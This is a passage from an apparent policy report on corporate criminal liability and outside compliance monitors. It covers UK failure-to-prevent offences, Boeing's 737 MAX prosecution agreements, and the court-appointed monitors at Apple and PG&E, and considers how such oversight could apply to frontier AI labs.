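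Most of the large cases have ended in deals or guilty pleas. Standard Bank made the first British deferred prosecution agreement in 2015, over a section 7 charge, and companies including Sweett Group and Petrofac later pleaded guilty. In 2018 a jury considered the defence and convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had argued it did not need elaborate procedures. The company was dormant by then and had no money for a fine, so the judge imposed no punishment.

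In May 2026 a judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) between the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) and Ultra Electronics, a defence manufacturer. New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) describes it as the first DPA in five years and only the 12th overall. The case concerned the use of agents to seek public contracts in Algeria, and Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin June 2026* says it also involved agents in Oman. Ultra had reported itself in 2018. It agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, and for three years it must report to the SFO on how well its anti-bribery programme works.

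The company itself provides these reports, so they are weaker evidence than an independent monitor's would be. But a company that breaches a DPA does risk prosecution. Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026) notes that the SFO successfully defended its power to restart criminal proceedings against a company that had breached its DPA.

Because so many companies settle, courts have said little about what counts as adequate procedures. In 2025 the SFO charged United Insurance Brokers under section 7. Mondaq's *SFO update 2025 so far* (2025) pointed out that, if the company contested the charge, the case would be the first SFO case of this kind to go before a jury.

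### Failure to prevent fraud

The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies a similar design to fraud. Section 199 came into force on 1 September 2025. Prosecutors must prove three things:

- The company was a large organisation. In the previous financial year it must have met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet total above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. For a parent company, the figures cover the whole group.
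- A person associated with it committed one of the listed fraud offences. Associates include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf.
- That person intended to benefit the company, directly or indirectly, or a client to whom they were providing services on its behalf.

The company then has to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud when the offence happened, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. As usual when a defendant bears the burden of proof, the company only has to show that this is more likely than not (the balance of probabilities). A convicted company faces an unlimited fine.

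The size thresholds for section 199 exempt the small firms that account for most corporate manslaughter convictions. Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) advises that the offence covers fraud with a UK connection wherever the company is based, so an American lab that sells to British customers could be liable.

Nobody appears to have been charged under section 199 yet. In August 2026 the law firm Trowers & Hamlins knew of no prosecution or DPA. The Serious Fraud Office's *Find an SFO case* page lists an investigation, announced in April 2026, into three companies that worked on a home energy scheme, but its summary does not mention the offence. It is too early to conclude much from the lack of charges, because the offence does not apply to fraud committed before September 2025 and the Ultra investigation lasted eight years.

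### The wider rule on senior managers

Prosecutors can also use the senior manager rule against a company if the offender is senior enough. The rule has applied to economic crimes since 26 December 2023, according to HSF Kramer, and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended it to all offences.

Courts will face the same argument as in manslaughter cases over what counts as a substantial part of a big company. But under section 250 one manager must be guilty of the whole offence, so prosecutors cannot combine the failings of several. The company also cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. If a lab's head of safety committed a crime by knowingly giving a regulator false test results, the lab would be guilty too, however good its compliance programme was.

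In *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026), Clifford Chance expects this to matter when prosecutors struggle to prove that an individual was dishonest, because they could instead charge the company with a more technical offence that does not involve fraud.

### Putting the burden on the company

| | Corporate manslaughter | Failure to prevent fraud | Senior manager rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an individual be guilty of a crime? | No | Yes, an associate at any level | Yes, a senior manager |
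| How does evidence about the organisation matter? | It helps to prove a gross breach | It can establish the company's defence | It is no defence |
| Who has to prove the point? | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | The company, on the balance of probabilities | The prosecution must prove the manager's guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

Police needed years to reconstruct how UK Athletics worked, which supports the Australian commission's case for putting the burden of proof on the company. The state can compel documents, as Gans rightly says, but investigators still have to know what to ask for and understand what they get. Reversing the burden would also make it harder for companies to benefit from missing records. In the example of the Australian lab that cut its tests to four days, thin testing left prosecutors with less evidence that anyone knew of the danger. If the lab had to prove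 that its precautions were reasonable, the thin testing would count against it.

However, the defence can reward paperwork. Section 199 defines prevention procedures as procedures "designed to prevent" fraud. A company need not show that they worked, and could hardly do so, since the defence arises only after somebody has committed a fraud. Companies will therefore collect risk assessments, training logs and signed policies, the visible markers that Hill and Shapira warn are easiest to fake.

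How far this works depends on how closely a court examines the company's procedures. Suppose a supervisor at a large valve maker commits fraud by signing a false certificate to get a sale through. In its defence, the company points to its training video and its poster about testing. A good prosecutor would ask why it kept the shipping bonus, how many earlier certificates anyone had checked, and what happened to staff who held up a delivery. A jury might well find that the procedures were not reasonable. But if the case ends in a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), no jury hears those questions, and the public has to rely on prosecutors to have asked them.

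Section 199 could already apply to some conduct at a frontier lab. If a salesperson lied to a customer about a model's safety tests to win a contract, the lab might have to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such lies. Honestly releasing a model after too little testing would not be fraud, so section 199 would not apply. Ministers can add offences to the section's list without a new Act, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already listed, and certain money laundering offences. Copying section 199 to cover harm caused by AI would therefore need new legislation.

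## Boeing: a deferred prosecution and its aftermath

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge over its 737 MAX airliner through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors relied on the company to report on its own reforms. Three years later they decided it had broken the agreement, but in 2025 they agreed to drop the charge. Meanwhile, an expert panel examined Boeing's safety culture, and shareholders sued its directors.

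### What Boeing admitted

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, MCAS, a system that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, had activated. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines made the nose rise in a certain sharp, high-speed turn.

Boeing's admissions, set out in full in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), are about pilot training. MCAS was originally designed to activate only in a high-speed turn. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including the low speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decide whether an aircraft is airworthy about the expansion, but not the separate FAA group that decides how much training pilots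 need when they switch from an older model.

That group had provisionally accepted a course that pilots could finish in a few hours on a computer or tablet. A stricter decision could have required time in a full-flight simulator, which would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines. In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed in a simulator that MCAS was working at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two pilots then hid the change from the training group, which agreed to delete MCAS from its report. The manuals and training materials for US airlines also left it out.

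Prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the training group. The charge did not cover the design of MCAS, the quality of work in Boeing's factories or the deaths. According to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*, prosecutors said they had no evidence that the deception played a role in the crashes. But Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas who handled the case, ruled in 2022 that the conspiracy had directly harmed the victims' relatives, which gave them legal rights as crime victims.

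### Three years without a monitor

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing had to pay $2.51 billion, of which less than a tenth, $243.6 million, was a fine. The fine equaled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, and was at the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range. Airlines were to get $1.77 billion for the months when they could not fly the MAX, minus whatever Boeing had already paid them, and the victims' families were to get $500 million.

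Prosecutors decided against a monitor. They reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior management had not facilitated it, and that other employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change. Boeing had also begun to reform by creating a board safety committee and making all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units. For the next three years, Boeing would test its own compliance programme, meet prosecutors at least every three months and write at least three reports.

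This reasoning attributes the crime to two pilots, but Boeing admitted that one of its stated objectives in designing the MAX was to avoid simulator training. The chief technical pilot had written that he would be blamed if a simulator requirement cost Boeing tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors also knew about Boeing's 1989 conviction, its 2006 non-prosecution agreement and its 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

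A jury later acquitted a technical pilot, who argued mainly that he was a scapegoat for failures in Boeing's corporate culture. Prosecutors never charged an executive. Baughman's *Prosecution Deferred* uses the case to illustrate a double standard in which prosecutors resolve practically every corporate criminal case through a deferred prosecution agreement but rarely offer one to individuals.

The families had no say in the agreement. In February 2020 the Justice Department told one of their representatives that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. O'Connor ruled in 2023 that the department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors before the deal, but that he had no authority to review or change its terms.

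### The door plug and the breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the DPA's term ended, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors had six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had complied. On 14 May they told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a compliance programme that could prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

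They explained this decision in an attachment to the 2025 agreement, which records the prosecutors' views and is not an admission by Boeing. By their account, Boeing had improved the way it communicated with regulators, which was the subject of the charge, but had not extended its anti-fraud controls far enough into its factories. Before delivering a 737 MAX to a US customer, a Boeing employee certifies to the FAA that the aircraft is airworthy, relying on records from the factory floor. Prosecutors found three problems with that work and its records:

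- Workers often had to correct missed or faulty steps later, out of sequence, which makes defects more likely. Boeing's own assessments identified this risk between 2021 and 2023, but senior executives put moving aircraft through the factory first.
- Workers are supposed to record every installed part they remove, so that somebody checks its return. Boeing received numerous reports that they had not done so.
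- Mechanics and inspectors stamp each task as complete. Boeing received hundreds of reports of violations and responded with training, but did not do enough to test whether the training worked. In April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

Boeing's case resembles the valve maker's false certificate on a much larger scale, including the new training course. Employees had reported the stamping violations internally, and the FAA had acted repeatedly over removed parts since 2019. Yet in three years of meetings with Boeing, prosecutors found no breach until after the door plug came off. The families argued that the accident forced the government to act, although prosecutors do not mention it in their account of the breach. A monitor might have discovered the problems sooner, but one told to look only for fraud might not have inspected the factories.

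### The plea deal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. The U.S. Department of Justice proposed three years of probation with an independent monitor, and Boeing would spend $455 million on compliance and safety. Some families opposed the deal and wanted the court to choose the monitor.

O'Connor rejected it that December. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), he first objected to a clause under which prosecutors would select the monitor in keeping with the department's "commitment to diversity and inclusion". The department assured him that it would choose on merit, but he was not convinced, because the government's own definition of diversity included race. He thought the public needed to be confident that the monitor was chosen for competence alone.

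He also objected that the deal sidelined the court. Boeing could reject one of six candidates for monitor, and prosecutors would choose from the rest. The monitor would report to prosecutors, and the deal barred the judge from requiring Boeing, as a condition of probation, to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations. Prosecutors said they had long experience with monitors and would enforce the recommendations themselves. O'Connor replied that they had already supervised Boeing for three years and that, if Boeing had broken the DPA, their attempt to ensure compliance had failed.

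### A consultant in place of a monitor

The families had opposed the plea deal, but the agreement that replaced it was weaker. In May 2025 prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. They valued the agreement at more than $1.1 billion, including a new fine of $243.6 million and $444.5 million for the families. Boeing would spend the other $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, and could count money it had spent since July 2024. The new fine and the one Boeing had paid in 2021 together reached the legal maximum.

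Boeing had to hire an "independent compliance consultant" instead of a monitor. Boeing proposes a candidate, and prosecutors approve or reject the choice. The consultant observes Boeing's tests of its own compliance programme, makes recommendations and sends prosecutors at least two reports, which normally stay confidential. Boeing can reject any recommendation if it gives prosecutors its reasons. The consultant may not review the substance of Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, because the FAA oversees those. The role is therefore close to the Advisor on Ford and Hess's scale, though the consultant must also tell prosecutors about any suspected crime.

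The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report* (2025) states that relatives of more than 110 victims supported the agreement, wanted some settlement before trial, or did not object. One man wrote that his grief returned every time the case came up in court. Other families wanted a trial and disputed nearly every reason the government gave.

| Issue | The government | Objecting families | The courts |
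|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing at trial | A jury had acquitted the technical pilot, and Boeing might dispute the breach | The risk was not real | O'Connor called the claim "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession |
| Outside supervision | Boeing had improved, and the FAA had inspectors in its factories | Boeing needed an independent monitor | O'Connor agreed with the families |
| Money | Boeing would pay the maximum fine and compensate families now | A higher fine was possible, and Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction | O'Connor did not need to decide |
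| A new breach | Prosecutors could charge Boeing again | The time limit had passed | The appeal court agreed with the government |

O'Connor nevertheless dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. Prosecutors had once insisted that Boeing could not fix its culture without a monitor, and now they trusted it to choose its own consultant. But a judge can refuse a dismissal only in narrow circumstances, such as bad faith by the prosecutor, and he found none. Refusing would not have led to a trial anyway, because prosecutors had already promised not to pursue the charge even if he refused.

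The families appealed and lost. On 31 March, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the NPA and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. It also declined to rule on the families' challenge to the 2021 deal, which was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from that agreement. The families asked the full court to reconsider, calling the mootness ruling a loophole that lets companies game the courts (Chiem 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

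The NPA is due to run until at least May 2027, although prosecutors can end it early. It is therefore too soon to judge how Boeing behaves without supervision. Other companies have also reoffended after such agreements.

### The expert panel

The criminal case was about fraud, so nobody in it was responsible for assessing Boeing's safety culture. Congress had assigned that work separately in a 2020 law, which required the FAA to convene independent experts to study manufacturers, chiefly Boeing, whose employees carry out some certification work on the FAA's behalf. The experts came from the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* says they included Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at MIT whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash.

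The panel was already at work when the door plug failed, and its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out seven weeks later. NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’* reports that the experts reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and held over 250 interviews and meetings with employees at six Boeing sites. They then compared what the company said about safety with what its staff described.

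The reviewers found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff, and no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's own descriptions. Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024) reports that employees did not trust the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting programme, and preferred to go to their managers. Boeing had reorganised the unit that does certification work for the FAA, which made it harder to retaliate against the unit's members. But pslhub's summary, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), notes that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

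Interviews and surveys record what people believe, and distrust of a hotline does not prove that anyone has suffered for using it. The hundreds of stamping reports suggest that many employees did speak up. Still, the panel learned things that an ethics code or training log would not have revealed, and staff surveys could be useful at AI labs too. The panel also had unusual access, because Congress had ordered the review and Boeing needs the FAA's approval to sell aircraft.

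In its statement *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, and said it was tracking each one. After the door plug failure, it had also stationed full-time inspectors at every major Boeing factory, with free access to staff. These inspectors are probably the strongest outside check on Boeing, and prosecutors relied on them when giving up the monitor. No US regulator has inspectors stationed inside frontier labs, so a prosecutor who settled with a lab on similar terms would have much less outside oversight to rely on.

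### The suit against Boeing's directors

Shareholders sued Boeing's leaders, whom prosecutors had not pursued, on the company's behalf under Delaware's oversight duty. They had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith. Failing to set up any reporting system or ignoring clear warnings can prove bad faith. Hill and Shapira add that knowingly approving a business plan that puts profit ahead of compliance can also prove it.

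Boeing's directors argued that no records showed anyone warning them about the MAX at the time. In September 2021 a Delaware court treated the lack of records as evidence against them and let the case proceed. If an aircraft maker's board has no record of discussing a new model's safety, it was probably not trying hard enough to oversee safety, or somebody has hidden the evidence.

The shareholders' lawyers had also reviewed more than 44,000 internal documents about how directors and officers handled air safety. The case settled for about $240 million, of which the lawyers received almost $40 million. It never went to trial, so no court made a final ruling on whether the directors had breached their duty. Because the claim belonged to Boeing, the compensation was for the company, not the victims' families.

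The suit gave directors of other companies a reason to ask about safety and keep a record of the answers. A board could do some of this by adding a safety item to every agenda and approving whatever management presents, but that would be another form of cosmetic compliance. The claim that directors ignored warnings is harder to defeat this way, because a fuller record also shows what they knew.

### Could shareholders sue a lab's directors?

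How well the Boeing shareholder suit applies to an AI lab depends on who owns the lab. Shareholders of a private Delaware company can bring the same kind of suit, but there are few of them. Large investors may sit on the board they would have to sue, and employees with shares may fear for their jobs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's shareholders would have to argue that the safety of its AI models is a central risk for the whole group. That is harder than arguing that aircraft safety is central to Boeing, though it gets easier as more of Alphabet's business depends on AI. A publicly traded Delaware lab comes closest to Boeing's position, because it has many shareholders, and specialist lawyers look for cases against such companies.

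Another obstacle, besides ownership, is that the duty is mainly about preventing lawbreaking. Boeing's directors oversaw a business with detailed safety laws, but a lab that shortens its own tests may not break any law, in which case its directors have no violation to overlook. Shareholders also sometimes benefit from an unethical culture, as Hill and Shapira point out. If a rushed release raised the share price and harmed only strangers, a lab's owners might have little reason to sue.

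Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records, which is how they find enough evidence to get past an early motion to dismiss. Delaware's 2025 amendments largely limit them to formal records, such as board minutes and the papers directors received, and make emails and other internal messages much harder to get. Hill and Shapira warn that this may make such suits less useful against flawed cultures. A claim based on what the minutes leave out, like the one against Boeing's board, could still succeed. But if a lab's executives ignored warnings that testers sent in a chat channel, shareholders might never see the messages they needed to start the case.

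## Apple and Pacific Gas and Electric: monitors appointed by a court

Judge O'Connor objected that Boeing's proposed monitor would answer to prosecutors and not to him. Two other federal judges had monitors who answered to them. One monitor spent two years at Apple after the company lost a price-fixing case. The other spent almost five years at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, after a gas explosion led to the company's conviction. Both appointments followed a trial, whereas most monitors are appointed under a deal with prosecutors.

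### Apple fights its monitor

In July 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. *Plaintiff United States' Final Judgment and Plaintiff States' Order Entering Permanent Injunction* (Cote, 2013), issued that September, required Apple to hire an antitrust compliance officer, train staff every year and accept an outside monitor for two years. The monitor could interview anyone at Apple and copy any document his work required.

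But the monitor's task was narrow. He had to assess whether Apple's antitrust policies, procedures and training were reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations. If he found evidence of a violation, he had to pass it to the Justice Department and the states that had sued alongside it, and he could not investigate further himself. The department had wanted a monitor who could check whether Apple was obeying the judgment, according to Courthouse News' *Apple E-Book Injunction Less Strict Than Sought*.

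On the government's recommendation, Cote appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, on 16 October 2013. Relations broke down quickly, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015). Within six days Bromwich asked to interview Apple's directors. Apple replied that he had to wait, because the judgment required him to assess the company's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. He then wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and to the board, complaining of obstruction and asking to deal with them directly rather than through outside lawyers. All his earlier monitorships had come from settlements, and none of those companies had hired outside lawyers to deal with him.

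Apple and Bromwich, its monitor, also fought over his fees. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, plus $1,025 an hour for an antitrust lawyer, because antitrust was not his field. He billed $138,432 for the first two weeks. Apple had to pay, but the government approved the terms. The appeal judges called this arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Apple could either tolerate whatever the monitor did or make complaints that threatened the income of someone working for the judge. After mediation, Bromwich's rate fell to $1,000 an hour.

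Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship. When Bromwich submitted a statement as part of the government's reply, Apple also asked her to remove him. She refused both requests in January 2014. The Second Circuit also declined to suspend the monitorship that February, but only after the government accepted a narrow reading of Bromwich's powers. Under that reading, he could assess the compliance programme and how Apple communicated it to staff, but could not investigate whether staff were obeying the law or demand documents and interviews on anything else.

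In May 2015 the same court let him stay. It called it "certainly remarkable" that an arm of the court had taken one party's side in litigation, but found no abuse of discretion in Cote's decision to keep him. One of the judges, Jesse Furman, thought Apple had made matters worse by letting its grievances accumulate. The judgment included a procedure for objections, but Apple did not take its complaint about the 90 days to Cote until they were nearly over.

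Apple still gained a lot by fighting. Besides the lower fee and the narrow reading, it got Cote to drop a plan for private monthly briefings with Bromwich and to confirm that employees could have a lawyer present at interviews. A frontier lab could also afford to fight a monitor in this way.

### What the judge's backing secured

For the first few months, Bromwich met few people at Apple other than lawyers. In *Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, Bromwich (2014) says Apple's cooperation improved in February 2014, when the appeal court refused to suspend his work. Cote issued two orders that month, and Apple then handed over most of the written material Bromwich had been waiting for. It also replaced its main contact and the outside lawyers who dealt with him. He eventually interviewed Cook and several independent directors.

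Apple had no formal antitrust procedures when the monitorship began. By the end, it had a set that Bromwich (2015), in *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, judged to be reasonably designed, "at least on paper". It had assigned an online course to about 10,000 employees. Senior executives told him that they now discussed antitrust more often when planning new business.

But Apple did not tell Bromwich whether or how it had used the new procedures. It also withheld the conclusions of its antitrust risk assessment and resisted questions about the launch of Apple Music, even though he thought the answers reflected well on the company. Every board member he interviewed that August and September knew about these refusals, and apparently none thought it was their job to stop them. The refusals and the board's attitude to them are better evidence of Apple's culture than the number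 of people who took a course. The monitorship cannot show whether the new programme was cosmetic, because Bromwich had no power to test it against what employees did.

None of the parties asked to extend the appointment of the monitor, Bromwich. Cote (2015), in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*, let it end that October, writing that Apple had "entirely revamped" its compliance programme and adopted the vast majority of Bromwich's recommendations. Apple still had to keep a compliance officer, hold annual training and give the government annual statements for about three more years, until the judgment expired. But the monitor's reports stopped, and Bromwich had doubted whether the programme would get the same attention without him.

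### Gas pipelines first, then wildfires

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes, according to *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022). In 2016 a jury convicted the company of six felonies, including obstructing the accident investigation. Its sentence included a monitor and five years of probation, which began in January 2017 under Judge William Alsup. Mark Filip, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, led the monitor's team.

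The monitor's original remit covered 15 technical requirements for gas pipelines, PG&E's ethics programme and its efforts to become a safer utility. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021) includes Filip's final report, which describes how his team and its outside engineering experts checked the gas work. PG&E had to pressure-test at least 500 miles of pipeline in two years. The team watched several tests, reviewed the results and confirmed that PG&E had tested 540 miles. It also audited pressure data to make sure PG&E had ended a risky practice, and independently calculated metal fatigue for 11 stretches of pipe.

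This was much closer to retesting equipment than to reviewing paperwork. Filip found sustained and substantial improvement, and no gas pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. But PG&E had started several of the reforms before he arrived, so the improvement was not all due to the monitorship.

Wildfires were outside the monitor's remit. In October 2017, fires that state investigators traced to PG&E equipment killed 22 people. In November 2018, the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise after a worn hook on a high-voltage tower failed. PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over that fire, although the Los Angeles Times article *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020) gives the death toll as 85.

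Alsup widened the monitor's remit to cover wildfires in late 2018 and early 2019, and added conditions to the probation:

- In April 2019 he ordered PG&E to obey the state's tree-clearance laws, meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan, keep reliable records and pay no dividends until it complied with the tree laws. Filip's team would make unannounced inspections and question workers in the field.
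- In May 2019 he ordered the directors and chief executive to visit Paradise and San Bruno and meet victims. A board committee had to track the wildfire work and report on it every quarter.
- In 2020 he made PG&E hire about 30 inspectors of its own to watch its tree contractors, record the age of critical tower parts and have an independent crew oversee tower inspections.

### Counting trees and poles

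In his first letter on the tree work, in July 2019, Filip identified 3,280 risky trees that PG&E's contractors appeared to have missed, Courthouse News reported. New guidance to the contractors had made little difference. PG&E replied that his findings matched its own internal review and promised to send a second crew to catch trees the first had missed, Courthouse News reported.

The team then sampled the work each year. The table covers areas at high risk of fire. Its tree figures are for PG&E's enhanced programme, which removes more than the law requires. The rates per mile are the problems found divided by the miles inspected.

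| Monitor's finding | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees that met PG&E's own standard | 98.6% (autumn) | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Tree problems missed per mile | 1.1 (autumn) | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Enhanced tree work done in the riskiest tenth of the area | 18.6% | 6.3% | 82.8% |
| Local power-line structures with a physical fault that PG&E's inspector had missed | 12% | 48% | 27% |

The first two rows seem to conflict for 2020, when the share of good trees rose slightly but the misses per mile tripled. The team inspected much denser forest that year, with about 270 trees per mile compared with 80 the year before. A company could truthfully quote the percentage while the danger per mile of line grew. Even in 2021, Filip estimated that PG&E had missed about 60,000 trees across its high-risk territory.

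The third row comes from PG&E's own risk models. The company mostly met the mileage targets its regulator had approved, but until 2021 it did most of the work in places where fires were less likely. Filip called this "formalistic compliance". PG&E also met its 2019 and 2020 targets for rebuilding power lines to resist fire only by counting lines it was replacing because a wildfire had burned them. When Alsup read Filip's findings in October 2020, he wrote that these were "the same problems that offender PG&E has long had".

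The figures for power-line structures are less reliable because Covid restrictions cut the sample from 1,652 in 2019 to 94 in 2020. Few of the faults were emergencies. But PG&E was also slow to fix faults it had found itself. By 2021 it had more than 500,000 outstanding repair orders, at an estimated cost of over $3 billion. One was for a rotten wooden crossarm that an inspector had reported in August 2019. The repair was due by February 2020 but still had not been done in June 2021, when the crossarm broke and started a small fire.

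Filip saw leadership turnover as one obstacle. During the monitorship, PG&E had five chief executives, five heads of safety and 45 different board members. Many longer-serving employees doubted that managers wanted to hear bad news.

### PG&E's account and the judge's

PG&E disputed that little had changed. Its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021) says its dialogue with Alsup led to "numerous concrete actions" that had made its system safer. The company had begun switching off power lines ahead of windstorms, and afterwards found about 1,450 cases of damage or other hazards that could have started a fire had the lines been live. In July 2021 it adjusted its equipment to cut the power faster when something touched a line. It reported 46 per cent fewer ignitions in high-risk areas than its three-year average. That figure is PG&E's own and covers only a few months, but Filip agreed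 that the early signs were good and thought the shutoffs had almost certainly saved lives.

On 19 January 2022, six days before the probation expired, Alsup wrote that he "must acknowledge failure" in the effort to rehabilitate PG&E (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation*, 2022). By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, which burned nearly 1.5 million acres and killed 113 people. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* counts 111 deaths. Filip's report probably explains the difference, because it lists 113 wildfire deaths, two of which occurred in 2015, before the probation began.

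He blamed PG&E's reliance on contractors for tree work and a culture of keeping the power on. His main example was the Dixie Fire of July 2021. Two of the three customers on a remote line lost power at dawn, which could have meant that a tree had fallen on it. The third, a railway, had battery backup, so PG&E could have switched off the line without inconveniencing anyone. The company left the power on until a worker reached the tree at 4.40 that afternoon and found it burning. The fire became the second largest in California's history.

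### Why five years were not enough

The monitor's mandate was written in response to the previous disaster. Of the 111 people killed by wildfires during the probation, 106 died in 2017 and 2018, before the monitor's wildfire work began in earnest in early 2019. The danger was already known from the two deaths in 2015. Still, an earlier order might not have prevented the Camp Fire, since tree inspections would not have found a worn hook on a tower. The Dixie Fire broke out after wildfires had been part of the mandate for more than two years.

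PG&E also had decades of neglect to make up for. Its high-risk territory contains 25,500 miles of local power lines, and the enhanced tree programme, at 1,800 miles a year, would take 14 years to cover them. Alsup thought PG&E was at least seven years from catching up on its legal duties to clear trees. A monitor can find dangerous trees but cannot clear a backlog that large. The gas work was easier because PG&E had been doing it since 2010 and could finish several of the tasks the court had set.

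PG&E's management chose to lower the company's annual targets and to send crews to safer areas first, and the backlog does not explain either choice. Where the crews worked changed quickly. Filip raised the problem in October 2020, a new chief risk officer took over the planning that autumn, and the next year most of the enhanced work was in the riskiest places.

Alsup's power had limits too, some of which he set himself. He proposed making PG&E shut off dangerous lines before windstorms. The company objected that customers depended on electricity, and he reluctantly decided not to order the shutoffs, though he still urged them. PG&E later adopted shutoffs voluntarily, and in 2019 its local lines started no fires in severe windstorms. After customers complained, it relaxed the criteria for shutoffs. The next year a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed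 four people. If the shutoffs had been a condition of probation, PG&E would have needed the judge's permission to relax the criteria. Alsup also regretted that he hadn't required more than 30 inspectors.

The judge had less choice about when to end PG&E's probation, because the law appeared to cap it at five years. ABC10 reported that he invited prosecutors to ask for an extension and that they declined. By then he feared that PG&E needed to be split into at least two companies, but he only suggested this and did not order it.

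Other supervisors took over in 2022. California's utilities regulator set up an Independent Safety Monitor for PG&E, and the *ISM Status Update Report* cites Filip's findings as part of the reason. FEP, which wrote the *Annual Compliance Report* (2023), monitors PG&E under two state-court judgments over the 2019 Kincade Fire and the Dixie Fire. It samples PG&E's inspections, notifies the company and local prosecutors of each failure to meet a commitment, and tracks whether PG&E has fixed it. PG&E has therefore remained under outside pressure, and nobody can yet say how it would behave without it.

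### A court's monitor inside a lab

If a court appointed a monitor at a frontier lab, as Florida has proposed for OpenAI, the monitor would need staff who can rerun a test for dangerous capabilities and judge whether the lab's testers tried hard enough to find them. Filip had experts with the technical expertise his job required, who could recalculate the fatigue life of a pipe. A team of lawyers could confirm that a testing policy exists and that employees have taken a course on it, which is roughly as far as Bromwich got.

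The team would also need to check records against the work actually done. Filip's inspectors found trees that PG&E had marked as finished but nobody had cut, and 1,541 database entries that listed "no work required" for trees assessed as needing removal. At a lab, the team would compare the safety report on a model with the raw test logs, the messages between testers and managers, and the model itself. The lab would probably cite trade secrets and security to withhold some of this, much as Apple cited legal privilege. The court's order should therefore specify what the monitor may see, when interviews start, who sets the fees and how quickly the judge will rule if the lab refuses a request.

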